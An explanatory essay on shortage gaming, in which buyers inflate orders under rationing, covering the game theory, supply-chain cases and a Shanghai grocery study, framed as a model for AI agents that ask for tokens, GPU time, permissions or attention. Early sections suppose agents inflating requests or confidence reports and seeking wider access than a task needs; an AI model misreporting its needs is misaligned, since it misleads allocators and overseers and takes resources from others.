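# Shortage gaming as a model for AI agents that misreport their needs

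## What shortage gaming is, and how AI agents come to ask for resources

Shortage gaming is asking for more of a scarce good than one needs because one expects the seller to cut every request. Researchers have studied it mainly among firms that buy from a common supplier. For example, suppose a supplier has 100 units of a product to ship this month. One buyer can use 20 units, and two others can use 60 each. Together they can use 140, so the supplier has to decide who will go short. It doesn't know how much each buyer can use, only how much each one requests on an order form.

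A buyer's *need* is the most of the good it can use for the task at hand, so the needs here are 20, 60 and 60. Its *request* is the amount it says it needs. The *allocator* is whoever shares out the good, here the supplier, and it sees requests but not needs. *Capacity* is the total the allocator can give, here 100. The *allocation rule* is the published formula that determines how much each buyer gets, given everyone's requests.

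Under a common formula, the *proportional rule*, each buyer in a shortage gets a share of capacity equal to its share of total requests. If all three buyers are honest, each gets about 71% of what it asked for, so a buyer that needs 60 gets about 43. If that buyer asks for 120 while the others stay honest, it gets the full 60.

Buyers inflate their orders because they expect a cut, whether or not one is coming. During the pandemic's supply problems, Fortune (2021) reported an example from Eric Oak, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence. A manufacturer that expects only 80% of its order to arrive might order 120% of what it needs, so that it receives 96%. This works for one manufacturer, but if all of them do it and supply stays the same, only two thirds of each order arrives and every manufacturer is back to 80% of what it needs. The supplier's orders now exceed what it can ship by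 50%.

### The rationing game and the bullwhip effect

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gave the idea its standard form. It listed the "rationing game" as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders to a supplier vary more than the buyer's own sales, and the variation grows at each step from shop to factory. Procter & Gamble noticed this with diapers. Babies use them at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied more than shop sales, and the company's own orders for materials varied even more.

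One of the other three causes is that buyers read a jump in sales as a sign of more to come and raise their forecasts. Another is that they save up orders and place them in batches. The third is that they stock up when the price is low and stop buying when it rises. In the rationing game, the pressure comes from rival buyers, because a retailer that fears a shortage also fears that other retailers are already ordering more.

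Some earlier research attributed much of the bullwhip effect to bad judgement, such as forgetting about goods already on order. Lee and colleagues showed that buyers who make no mistakes would produce it too. In their model of the rationing game, retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce, and the manufacturer applies the proportional rule if output falls short. Each retailer then does best to order more than it would if supply were unlimited. Teaching buyers to order more sensibly will not cure the problem, because they are already ordering sensibly given the rule they face. The cure is to change the rule, what buyers know about supply, or the terms on which they can cancel.

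Inflated requests send goods to the buyers who exaggerate most, who may not be the ones who can use them. They also deprive the supplier of its best source of information about demand. Lee and colleagues wrote that order data then have "little or even negative informational value" to a manufacturer. The value can be negative because a firm that enlarges its factory to meet orders nobody meant may end up worse off than if it had ignored the orders.

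The term "shortage gaming" comes from *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, an article for managers by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang that appeared the same spring. It discusses the fourth cause of the bullwhip effect under the heading "Rationing and shortage gaming". Usage has since shifted a little. For instance, UNSW BusinessThink's *The bullwhip effect in supply chains and how to prevent it* applies the term to customers who order one product from many suppliers at once. That is one form of shortage gaming, but a buyer with a single supplier can do it just as well by inflating its order.

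### Phantom orders and hoarding

A *phantom order* is an order, or part of one, that the buyer does not want filled in full and often plans to cancel. Lee and colleagues describe phantom orders in the computer industry in the 1980s, when firms several times believed that memory chips were running short. Customers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and cancelled the rest. A firm that needs 1,000 chips and orders 1,000 from each of three suppliers has placed phantom orders for 2,000 chips. In the opening example, a buyer that needs 60 units and orders 120 has placed a phantom order for the extra 60.

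*Hoarding* is building up a private stock for fear that supply will fail. The hoarder does want the goods. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) gives an example from the petrol shortage that followed Superstorm Sandy on the east coast of the United States in 2012. A man waiting in a half-mile line with his tank three-quarters full told a reporter that he just wanted to have the petrol because nobody knew how long the shortage would last.

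Shortage gaming and hoarding lead to different results if the allocator fills the whole request. The man in the petrol line would drive home content, but the buyer with a phantom order would have 60 unwanted units to cancel, return or store. In shortage gaming, the buyer inflates a request because they expect it to be cut, and the inflated request usually contains a phantom order. A hoarder asks for more because they fear going without later, which can produce a request of exactly the same size.

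The boundary is not always clear. By the definition above, a full tank exceeds the driver's need because it is of no use for today's drive, but the driver could fairly reply that insurance is also a use. The motives also reinforce each other. *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* (Sterman and Dogan, 2015) describes customers who respond to late and partial deliveries by seeking larger safety stocks and placing extra orders, often through several channels. Both responses make the scarcity worse. The title is the caption of a Second World War cartoon, which Sterman recalls in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*. In the cartoon, a store manager has caught a shopper with dozens of cans of rationed food, and the shopper offers the caption as a defence. The defence has some merit, since a calculating shopper would stock up first if the hoarders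 really were on their way.

An allocator that sees only the number 120 cannot tell the motive behind it, and the motive affects the remedy. Sterman points out that a purchase limit should ease a shortage if buyers are calculating, but may deepen it if they are frightened, because the limit confirms their fear.

### What an AI agent is and what it asks for

*Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents may do, describes an agent as a large language model paired with tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something in the world. A control program called the harness runs them in a loop. At each step, the harness gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model either calls another tool or declares the task complete. For example, an agent told to make the bank transfer that its user emailed Alice about would have to find the email,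 read the details and then call the tool that moves the money.

Definitions of AI agents vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 widely used agents, requires four properties rather than choosing among existing definitions: the system works with little supervision, breaks a high-level goal into steps, changes its environment through tools, and copes with vague instructions across a range of tasks. It adds that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention. The same is true of "request", which here means output, either a sentence or a tool call, that an allocator acts on.

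Agents have to ask for resources because those resources are scarce. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (May 2026) reported that companies including ServiceNow and Uber had already used up their AI budgets for the year. A person might send a model dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent working alone can generate thousands of requests.

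**A budget for a task.** Companies measure this work in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, or in hours on GPUs, the chips that run the models. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for developers using Anthropic's Claude models, shows how a spending cap works. The developer sets the cap when the agent starts. When spending reaches it, the agent pauses with its files and conversation intact, and a person or a supervising program decides whether to raise the cap.

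In Avilla's demonstration, an agent has to write a brief on a software market under a deliberately tiny spending cap of ten cents. It makes 11 tool calls, spends 12 cents and pauses before writing any of the brief. The platform checks spending only between calls to the model, so an agent can overshoot its cap slightly. Avilla raises the cap to $5.00, and the agent finishes at $1.83. At the pause, the decider could see the money spent, the tokens used and a log of every tool call, but could not tell from these that the agent had spent less than 7% of what the job would cost. The need is also hard to define, because the instructions tell the agent to keep researching until it is confident that the brief is complete, so the agent's own output determines how much is enough.

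Nobody in the demonstration asks the agent for an estimate, but when a supervisor does ask, the answer is a request in exactly the supplier's sense. An agent can also signal a need for more resources in a less obvious way. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer limit, a token allowance for a whole task with a running countdown that only the model can see. When the allowance is clearly too small, the model may decline the task, shrink it or stop early, and Anthropic advises developers who meet unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes. If developers follow that advice, a refusal has the same effect as a request for more tokens, whatever caused it.

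Agents compete for a limited resource when they share a budget, whereas a single agent working under its own cap has no rivals. In Docker's software for running agents, an agent that delegates part of its work shares its budget with the agents it delegates to, so whatever one of them uses is unavailable to the rest.

An agent may ask for **a place in a queue or a share of a coordinator's attention**. A program usually decides whether to grant the request. A scheduler for a GPU cluster has a record of which jobs are waiting, when they arrived and what priority was claimed for each, but it can't tell how much harm an hour's delay would really do. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a version of this in which several agents compete for a limited supply of cheap GPU hours and can pay a fee for a guaranteed place.

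Attention can be scarce in much the same way when a coordinating program has more offers of help than it can use. In one setting from *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), six agents compete to supply content in answer to a query, and the platform picks two. Each agent reports how confident it is, and the platform acts on that report without seeing the agent's actual belief. Here an agent can inflate its confidence rather than a quantity, so reporting 95% when the evidence supports 70% is the counterpart of ordering 120 units.

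**Access to a tool or to data.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach, including its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. A *permission* is the right to use a tool, open data or take a kind of action. An agent with low autonomy often pauses for approval, which may come from a person or from a program that applies a written policy. Either one is given the proposed action, perhaps with a reason and a record of earlier steps, but can't directly see whether narrower access would have been enough. Suppose an agent has to summarise one folder and asks to read the whole drive. The task may depend on files elsewhere, or the wider access may just save the agent from having to ask again.

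Permissions are less like the supplier's 100 units than tokens are. A permission is granted in full or at one of a few levels, and letting one agent read a database leaves no less access for the next. The approver's time and tolerance for risk are scarce.

### When honesty is the best request

In each of these cases, an allocator acts on a report about something it cannot observe, as the supplier does with its order forms. This raises the questions of when an honest request is the agent's best request and whether the answers researchers have found for firms also hold for AI agents.

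"Best" is ambiguous when the outcome depends on what everyone else asks for, and game theory offers two ways to define it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of requests such that no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. Every buyer may be inflating its request and know that the inflation is pointless, yet each would lose by being the only one to stop.

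A *truthful rule*, also called strategy-proof, must meet a much stronger condition. Under such an allocation rule, requesting exactly what one needs is a best choice whatever the others request, so a buyer has no reason to guess its rivals' orders.

If the supplier ignored the order forms and shipped a third of its stock to each buyer, no buyer could gain by lying, but stock would be wasted. The buyer that needs 20 units would receive 13 that it cannot use, while the other two would each be about 27 short. Using the requests without rewarding exaggeration is harder, but it is possible in at least some settings. *Credit Fairness* (2026) proves this for a rule that divides a shared pool of resources round by round. In one of the shortage cases in the proof, an agent's report only sets an upper limit on what the agent can receive, and raising a limit that the agent has not reached does not change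 its allocation.

Whether such results carry over to AI agents depends on what an agent gains or loses by exaggerating. In Lee and colleagues' model, a retailer loses money on every unit left over and every sale it misses, and the cost of leftovers limits how much it exaggerates. An AI agent that receives twice the tokens it needs faces no such penalty unless somebody arranges one, which suggests that agents might inflate their requests more freely than firms do. But a retailer has an owner who wants the profit, whereas an agent has only the tendencies its training and instructions have given it, and these may or may not include securing more than the task requires.

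## Why sharing a shortage in proportion to requests rewards inflated requests

Under the proportional rule, what an agent gets depends on its own request and on the total that everyone else requests. Call the agent's request r, the others' total S, and capacity K. If r + S is no more than K, there is enough for everybody and the agent gets r. In a shortage it gets

K × r / (r + S).

With S fixed, a larger r always makes this larger. An agent that needs n units and knows S can therefore work out the request that brings it exactly n:

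r = n × S / (K − n).

The formula applies when n is smaller than K and the others' requests leave less than n. If they leave enough, the agent's best request is n. For the buyer who needs 60 in the opening example, the formula gives 60 × 80 / 40, or 120.

The best request is S / (K − n) times the need. This multiple rises with S, so an agent that expects its rivals to inflate has to inflate more. It also rises with n. When capacity is 100 and the rivals request 120, an agent that needs 20 should request 30, but one that needs 60 should request 180. The second agent needs three times as much as the first but requests six times as much, so inflation distorts the agents' relative requests as well as the total.

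### Two agents and no limit on requests

Suppose two agents need 80 and 60 units and capacity is 100. If both are honest, they get about 57 and 43. But the second agent's best reply to a request for 80 is to request 120. The first agent's best reply to 120 is 480. The next replies are 720 and 2,880, and every full round multiplies both requests by six.

The requests never settle down. An agent whose need is below capacity can always get all of it by asking for enough. In a Nash equilibrium, both agents would therefore have to receive everything they need, since otherwise one of them would gain by asking for more. That is impossible because their needs add up to 140 units and there are only 100. The same reasoning rules out an equilibrium for any number of agents, as long as their total need exceeds capacity and they can request any amount without penalty.

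In practice, agents usually submit one request each and have to guess what the others will request. Without an equilibrium, they have no natural guess to make, and any request above an agent's need is the best reply to some request by its rival. Suppose the agent that needs 80 units guesses that its rival will honestly ask for 60. It should then ask for 240. But suppose its rival has thought a few steps further, expects a request for 480, and asks for 720. The agent that needs 80 then gets only 25 units. Its rival gets 75 because its guess was more pessimistic, and the 15 units it can't use go to waste.

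### Three agents and a limit on requests

A limit on the size of requests stops the escalation. Suppose the three buyers from the start, who need 20, 60 and 60 units, order from a supplier that has 100 units and accepts no order above 100. The equilibrium requests are 50, 100 and 100. They total 250, so the supplier fills 40% of each one, and the buyers get 20, 40 and 40. The small buyer gets exactly what it needs, and the other two would like more but have already reached the limit.

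Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, solves the general case of one supplier whose customers can each order without charge up to a cap. Each customer's best order is its need divided by the fill rate (the fraction of each order that the supplier delivers), or its cap if that is lower. For the small buyer, need divided by fill rate is 20 / 0.4, or 50. The only equilibrium divides the shortage according to the customers' caps, except that no customer receives more than it needs.

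If the buyers had been honest, they would have received about 14, 43 and 43. Gaming moved roughly six units from the two large buyers to the small one, and no unit went to a buyer that couldn't use it. The resulting allocation of 20, 40 and 40 is the same as the uniform rule would have given them for honest requests. But this depends on the caps being equal. If one of the large buyers could order up to 200, the allocations would be about 20, 53 and 27, although the two large buyers need the same amount.

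Inflated orders distort the supplier's information much more than they distort the division. The supplier sees orders for 250 units when the buyers need 140, and it can't correct for this by scaling the orders down. It could recover the small buyer's need by multiplying 50 by the fill rate, but an order of 100 shows only that a buyer needs at least 40. Needs of 20, 41 and 41 would produce the same three orders as needs of 20, 90 and 90, although the supplier would be 2 units short in the first case and 100 short in the second.

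When needs are equal, gaming does not change the division. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game in which two retailers each need 50 units, capacity is 90 and no request may exceed 100. In equilibrium both request 100 and get 45 each, just as they would if both requested 50. Thirty university students played the game in random pairs over 30 rounds, and their requests differed substantially from the equilibrium. Real people may not follow the incentives all the way to it.

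### The 1997 model: uncertain supply and uncertain sales

The examples so far assume that everyone knows there is a shortage and exactly how much they need. The rationing model of Lee and colleagues drops both assumptions. Its retailers are identical, and they order knowing only the probabilities of different levels of output and customer demand. The proportional rule applies in a shortage. A retailer loses p on each sale it misses and h on each unit left over.

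If supply were unlimited, each retailer would face the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The best order is the quantity at which the probability of having enough stock equals p / (p + h). If a missed sale and a leftover unit cost the same, the best order covers demand half the time.

Lee and colleagues prove that in a symmetric equilibrium, where all retailers order the same amount, each orders at least the newsvendor quantity, and strictly more under mild conditions on the randomness of supply and demand. A retailer that has ordered exactly the newsvendor quantity has a reason to add one more unit. If supply is ample, the extra unit arrives and roughly breaks even on average, because the newsvendor quantity is the point at which another unit stops adding expected profit. If supply is short, the retailer receives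 less than it wants, and ordering the extra unit brings it a little more. The retailer therefore keeps adding to its order until the expected cost of unwanted stock equals the expected gain.

Suppose, for example, that there are two retailers, demand at each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and p equals h, so the newsvendor quantity is 50. The manufacturer has enough to fill every order with probability one half and only 60 units otherwise. Solving the model's equilibrium condition gives an order of about 55 from each retailer. If the probability of a shortage rises to nine in ten, the order rises to about 83. Neither retailer gains from ordering more, since in a shortage each gets 30 units, the same as if both had ordered 50. If the shortage were certain, the equilibrium condition would have no solution, because no retailer would risk receiving its full order.

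Orders therefore depend on news about supply as well as on sales. Lee and colleagues point out that retailers order close to the newsvendor quantity in slack periods and well above it in busy ones, so their orders vary more than their sales. The problem can also spread along a supply chain. When wholesalers inflate their orders to a manufacturer, retailers realise that the wholesalers may run short, so they inflate their own orders too.

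### Which other rules have the same problem

Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, study allocation rules beyond the proportional one. In their model, a supplier sells to several retailers and announces in advance how it will turn orders into allocations. Only the retailer itself knows its best stock level. They prove that under a broad class of allocation rules, retailers order more than they need so that they get a better allocation.

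Liu (2012), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, calls a rule individually responsive if a buyer that orders more gets strictly more while the other orders stay the same. Such a rule invites inflation because whenever an honest order would leave a buyer short, a slightly larger order would leave it less short, so the honest order can't be the best one. The uniform rule isn't individually responsive, because a buyer already at the common ceiling gets nothing extra by asking for more.

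Rules other than proportional sharing can also reward inflated requests. The *linear rule* subtracts the same number of units from every request so that the allocations add up to capacity, and gives nothing to an agent whose request is smaller than the deduction. With honest requests of 80 and 60 and a capacity of 100, it takes 20 units from each agent and they get 60 and 40. This rule is individually responsive too. The agent that needs 60 can get its full need by asking for 100 instead of 60. The other agent's best reply is then to ask for 160, and the next two best replies are 180 and 240. Each full round adds 80 to both requests, so they grow more slowly than under the proportional rule, which multiplied them by six, but they still grow without limit.

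When the supplier caps requests at 100, the linear rule leads the three buyers with needs of 20, 60 and 60 to request 80, 100 and 100. They get 20, 40 and 40, the same as under the proportional rule, but total requests are 280 instead of 250. The small buyer has to inflate its request more because a fixed deduction takes a larger share of a small request.

According to Liu, Cachon and Lariviere also found that orders may have no equilibrium under individually responsive rules. Laboratory tests support the more basic prediction that people will not order honestly. In experiments at two Dutch universities, the ZLC, a logistics research centre in Zaragoza, found that fewer than 10% of orders matched true demand under either the proportional or the linear rule.

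An allocator need not always prefer honest requests. Cachon and Lariviere show that switching to a rule that makes honesty the best policy can lower the profits of the supplier, the supply chain as a whole and even the retailers. They also prove that no such rule maximises the retailers' total profits. A supplier may also have reason to keep a manipulable rule. In Liu's two-retailer model, the supplier can expect to sell at least as much under an individually responsive rule as under the uniform rule.

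### What happens when the allocator believes the requests

The harm grows when an allocator uses requests to decide how much capacity to build. In this example, the same three buyers share capacity under the proportional rule, with each request capped at 100. Their needs total 140, and only capacity changes.

| Capacity | Equilibrium requests | Total requested | Allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, 100, 100 | 250 | 20, 40, 40 |
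| 120 | 40, 100, 100 | 240 | 20, 50, 50 |
| 138 | 34, 100, 100 | 234 | 20, 59, 59 |
| 150 | 20, 60, 60 | 140 | 20, 60, 60 |

The first 38 units of new capacity almost end the shortage, yet total requests fall by only 16. A supplier watching its orders would conclude that it still needed much more capacity. The next 12 units end the shortage, and requests fall by 94. If the supplier had believed the original requests for 250 units and built enough capacity to meet them, 110 units of capacity would now be idle.

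The mistake is easier to make because factories take time to build. The supplier invests when orders are most inflated, and learns what buyers really need only after the new capacity is running. If unfilled orders stay on the books in the meantime, buyers cancel them once deliveries catch up, and the end of the shortage looks to the supplier like a collapse in demand.

*Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays* reports an experiment in which people played the supplier and chose how much to invest in capacity. Inflated orders from retailers created a self-reinforcing loop that led to excessive capacity, backlogs and costs. The players' decisions were poor compared with the best possible ones.

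A supplier that understands that buyers inflate their orders would do better, but Cachon and Lariviere show that even a fully rational supplier can choose more capacity under a manipulable rule than under one that makes honesty the buyers' best strategy. That capacity will still look far too small next to the orders it receives, so an outsider who compared the two might accuse the supplier of restricting supply when it had built generously.

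Inflated orders can also spread a shortage to suppliers that had none. In an example from Sanabria, one customer needs 20 units and splits its orders equally between two suppliers. A disruption leaves the first supplier with only 5 units to ship. The second can ship 22.5 units and has another customer that needs 10. With honest orders, the first customer gets 15 units and the other gets all 10. In equilibrium, the first customer doubles its order with both suppliers and gets its full 20. The second supplier now has orders for 30 units and must ration, so the other customer gets 7.5, even though it did not buy from the disrupted supplier.

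Total deliveries in this example rise from 25 to 27.5 because the inflated order uses the second supplier's spare capacity. Sanabria proves that inflation never lowers total deliveries in such a network, provided that each customer keeps dividing its orders among suppliers in the same proportions. This is a point in favour of inflated orders, but one customer in the example still loses a quarter of its supply.

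### What the argument depends on

The argument assumes that agents' needs are private, that requests carry no charge or penalty, that agents can cancel or return what they don't want, and that they expect rationing.

The allocator relies on requests because it can't see what each agent needs. If it could, it could apply the rule to needs instead. It makes no difference whether the agents can see each other's needs. In the worked examples, they know their rivals' requests perfectly and inflate their own anyway. An allocator can sometimes use a stand-in for need. Lee and colleagues report that General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard shared out scarce products according to past sales. A dealer then gains nothing by inflating an order, although it may gain by pushing up its sales. Liu cites Cachon and Lariviere's earlier finding that allocating by past sales can benefit the supplier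 but harm the retailers and the supply chain as a whole.

Charging agents for each unit they request, whether or not they receive it, limits how far requests escalate. In the earlier example of two agents with needs of 80 and 60 and no cap on requests, if a useful unit is worth ten times the charge, there is an equilibrium in which both request 250 and get 50. The requests are still heavily inflated. Rong, Snyder and Shen (2017), in *Bullwhip and reverse bullwhip effects under the rationing game*, study retailers that pay to reserve capacity and receive information about how much is available. They prove that an equilibrium always exists in this setting and that smaller reservation payments lead to a larger bullwhip effect.

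Retailers in the 1997 model inflate their orders even though they have to keep whatever arrives, so shortage gaming doesn't require free cancellation. But free cancellation greatly increases the inflation. In the numerical example with even odds of a shortage, the risk of ending up with unwanted stock limits each retailer's order to about 55. If retailers could return the surplus for a full refund, they would have no reason to limit their orders.

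Banning cancellations does little to deter inflated requests when every agent is sure of a shortage. Suppose 100 units are available, an agent needs 60, and its rival requests 80. If the agent requests 120, it receives exactly 60, so it has no excess to cancel. The ban deters inflation only to the extent that the agent thinks it might receive more than it needs, because supply may be ample or its rivals may request less than it expects.

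An agent's incentive to inflate its request depends more on whether it expects rationing than on whether capacity is actually short. If capacity exceeds total need and all the agents know this, each does best to request its need. But suppose capacity is 150, needs are 20, 60 and 60, and one of the large buyers wrongly believes that the other two will request 150 between them. It asks for 100 in order to receive 60, while the others request their true needs. Requests now total 180, so the supplier has to cut every order by a sixth. The mistaken buyer gets about 83 units, 23 more than it can use, and the honest ones get about 17 and 50. Its false belief has created a real shortage, which gives the honest buyers a reason to inflate their next orders.

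Lee and colleagues recommend that manufacturers share information about production and stock, so that buyers don't have to protect themselves against imaginary shortages. They acknowledge that this will not end buyers' competition for supply when a shortage is real.

Ample capacity also does not end the gaming if one agent benefits when another goes without. The retailers in Liu's model sell to the same customers, as neighbouring car dealers do, so each can charge more when its rival has less stock. Each retailer therefore wants extra stock partly to keep it from its rival. Liu proves that under any individually responsive rule there is no equilibrium until capacity passes a threshold, which can be higher than the total the retailers would buy if supply were unlimited. In one of Liu's numerical cases, with two closely matched retailers, the threshold is about 32% above that total.

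## Inflated orders and forecasts in real supply chains

The best-known cases of shortage gaming come from the electronics industry. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) describes a shortage of microprocessors in 1995, when Intel and AMD had to divide their output among computer makers such as Dell, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard. The computer makers placed multiple orders to improve their chances of supply. The chip makers could not tell these orders from real demand, so they stocked up on materials, ran overtime and built more capacity. Once the chip makers could fill the orders, the computer makers no longer needed to hedge, and the extra orders disappeared. This left the chip makers with large stocks, lower prices and capacity they didn't want.

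The story fits the theory closely, but Goncalves tells it in one paragraph, as motivation for a mathematical model, and gives no figures for orders, cancellations or sales. Another episode in the same paper shows why such figures matter. Intel ran short of Pentium III processors in November 1999 and planned a new plant. Later in 2000 it warned that revenue would disappoint, and blamed cancellations by large customers and a slowing economy. A customer that cancels during a slowdown may have placed a phantom order, or it may have wanted the chips when it ordered them and then lost sales.

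### Cisco's write-down of 2001

Cisco, which makes network equipment, is the most cited example of the cost of believing inflated orders. In April 2001 Cisco said it expected a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory, and Goncalves gives a loss of over $2.5 billion. The annual report, Cisco (2001), records a charge of $2.249 billion. The company reversed $187 million of this in the next quarter, mainly because getting out of commitments to buy parts cost less than it had expected. The net charge for the year was about $2.06 billion.

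The cause of Cisco's charge is less certain than its amount. According to MHL News' *Invisible duplicate orders impact sales forecasts*, customers and resellers grew tired of long waits and began to order from several distributors at once. Cisco stockpiled components and hired workers to keep up. Then customers cancelled the duplicates, and new orders did not come in. In its own explanation of the charge, Cisco cites a "sudden and significant decrease in demand" and does not mention duplicate orders.

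Both accounts can be true, since a slowdown reduces real orders and also removes the reason for placing false ones. Cisco's managers could not separate the two effects either. The company's chief strategy officer told the Wall Street Journal in 2001, "We knew there were multiple orders. We just didn't know the magnitude."

Cisco was also a buyer in a shortage. It reported that it had built up stocks of components with long delivery times, and committed to buying more, because those components had been scarce in the past. Some of the $2.249 billion may therefore reflect Cisco's own precautions against running out, in addition to any over-ordering by its customers. Cisco also reported that distributors could generally return unsold stock, which would have made over-ordering cheap for them. This gave them a motive for gaming but doesn't show how much gaming there was.

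Other well-known cases have the same weakness. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, reviewed the literature and found no case with firm evidence. The 1997 article by Lee and colleagues had suggested gaming among resellers of Hewlett-Packard and IBM products, but managers at Hewlett-Packard could not tell real orders from phantom ones, and IBM did not know how much of its increase in orders was real. One earlier study of a supply chain concluded that shortage gaming was a major problem but could not measure it separately from order batching. Another, of a Spanish supermarket, concluded that gaming was probably insignificant. Buyers can also over-order when they have no rivals, so even proof of excess orders would not prove gaming.

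### Runs on a grocery warehouse

To separate gaming from optimism, a researcher needs to compare the same buyer's orders when supply is ample and when it is short, with expected sales held constant. Bray and colleagues did this with records from the sixth-largest supermarket chain in China. The data cover a distribution centre in Shanghai and the 73 large stores it supplied, over 1,370 days from April 2011 to the end of 2014. The study counts one item in one store as one "product", which gives 3,251 products from 123 different items, including detergents, drinks and toilet paper. About 14 months of orders and shipments are missing because somebody lost an Excel file.

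Each morning, software recommends how much of each product a store should order. Its formula doesn't include the distribution centre's remaining stock. An employee sees the recommendation alongside the stock levels at the store and the centre, and changes about one order in ten. Any direct reaction to low stock at the centre must therefore come from employees.

They have good reason to react. When stock of an item was in the lowest tenth of its usual range, the centre filled only 36% of orders for it, compared with 95% otherwise. Half of the rationing periods lasted at least five days. Employees' bonuses also depend partly on how often their shelves are empty.

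The stores ordered about a third more often when the centre's stock was low. A store ordered a given product on 12.8% of days when the centre's stock was in its lowest tenth and on 9.6% of other days. Sixty of the 61 stores with at least 10,000 observations showed the pattern.

An expected jump in sales could also explain this pattern, by both draining the centre's stock and prompting stores to order. Bray and colleagues ran 16 versions of the comparison with different sets of controls, some of which included the following week's sales and prices as a stand-in for what employees expected. In every version, stores were significantly more likely to order when the centre's stock was in its lowest tenth, by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The reaction was also stronger for items that the centre rationed more. The gap in ordering between the lowest tenth of stock and the next tenth was 1.3 points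 for the least rationed quarter of items and 5.7 points for the most rationed quarter.

Two store managers confirmed the explanation in interviews and did not think the practice was antisocial. They thought it would have been negligent not to watch the centre's stock, and both assumed that other stores were watching it too.

Bray and colleagues call their result the first hard evidence of ration gaming. Economists had already measured the other three causes of the bullwhip effect in real data, but the case for ration gaming had relied on theory and anecdotes.

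### Early orders, not false ones

The stores in Shanghai did not inflate their orders as the computer makers supposedly did in 1995. The distribution centre fills orders first come, first served, and nearly always fills an order completely or not at all. Only 1.2% of orders were partly filled. A store that asked for twice what it wanted would usually receive all of it or nothing, so it had little reason to exaggerate, though it did have a reason to order before the others.

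Bray and colleagues compare the result to a bank run, and a small model in their paper shows how a run can start even when every store behaves sensibly. Each store normally keeps one unit of a product and reorders when it sells. The product will go out of fashion at some unknown date, and the centre will get no more of it. Suppose an average store can expect to sell nine more units before then, and an unsold unit costs as much as a missed sale. A store that could never reorder would do best to hold six units. While the centre has plenty, no store needs to hold that many. But with enough stores, there is an equilibrium in which the centre's stock falls gradually until it equals five units per store, and then every store orders five units at once and empties it.

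Nobody in this model lies, and every store receives what it asked for. The problem comes from moving the stock out of a shared warehouse and onto store shelves. Five units per store in the warehouse can go wherever customers turn up. Once those units are spread over the shelves, they can't be redirected, so some stores end up with leftovers while others turn customers away.

This is hoarding rather than phantom ordering, because the stores want everything they order. The strongest field evidence for "ration gaming" therefore shows that buyers react strategically to a coming shortage, but not how common false requests are. It also shows that an allocation rule can remove the reason to exaggerate without stopping hoarding. Cachon and Lariviere had proved that retailers have no reason to exaggerate when orders are filled one after another. The Shanghai stores had little reason to exaggerate,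 yet they still rushed to order before the warehouse ran out.

### How much of the bullwhip effect the runs explain

The comparisons so far show that runs happen, but not how much they add to the swings in orders. Measuring that would require observing the same supply chain without runs, so Bray and colleagues simulated this case with a *structural model*. Such a model describes the decision that produced the data, which lets a researcher change one part of the decision and work out what people would have done instead.

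In the model, a store decides each day how much of a product to order. It knows its own stock, the centre's stock and roughly how much it will sell the next day. It tries to keep down three costs over time: missing a sale, holding stock, and receiving and unpacking a delivery. The researchers cannot observe these costs, so they infer them from the store's behaviour. If shelves are rarely empty, a missed sale must be expensive compared with holding stock. If orders are large and infrequent, deliveries must be expensive. Random shocks to the cost of a delivery account for orders that the model can't otherwise predict. On average, the estimates imply that missing a sale costs a store about as much as holding one unit for 48 days.

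The researchers then hide the centre's stock from the simulated stores, which now assume that the centre will fill their orders at its long-run average rate. For one brand of sesame oil, the centre had filled 1,647 of 2,068 orders, so the simulated stores expect it to fill 80% whether the warehouse is full or nearly empty. Because they don't know when stock is low, they can't rush to order before it runs out. The researchers compute the stores' best orders under this assumption, simulate the whole supply chain again, and compare the result with what actually happened.

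They measure the bullwhip effect both by how much shipments vary compared with sales and by how much orders vary compared with demand. They calculate each measure for single products and then for items added up across all the stores.

| Measure of the bullwhip effect | Increase due to runs, one product in one store | Increase due to runs, one item across all stores |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments compared with sales | 6% | 7% |
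| Orders compared with demand | 11% | 19% |

The widely quoted range of 6% to 19% covers four different measures, not the margin of error around one estimate. Orders swing more than shipments because stores keep ordering goods that the centre can't send. The effect is larger when measured across all stores because they see the same low stock and order on the same days, so their orders no longer average out.

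Most of the bullwhip effect in this chain comes from stores ordering in batches. For a typical product, shipments varied 4.6 times as much as sales. One store usually sold zero, one or two packs of a strawberry milkshake a day, but received nothing on most days and then nine or 45 packs at once. Runs add roughly a tenth to the bullwhip effect. That estimate also depends on the model's assumption that employees weigh costs consistently and would still do so without information about the centre's stock. The finding that stores order more often when the centre's stock is low is more reliable than the percentages because it does not need that assumption.

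Bray and colleagues suggest that the chain stop showing its stores the centre's stock. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' advice to share information about supply. Goncalves' simulations also support sharing less information, because retailers inflate their orders as soon as they learn of delivery delays, and slower news gives the supplier time to catch up. The two positions are compatible if they concern different news. A full warehouse should reassure buyers who wrongly fear a shortage, but a nearly empty one gives them a reason to hurry.

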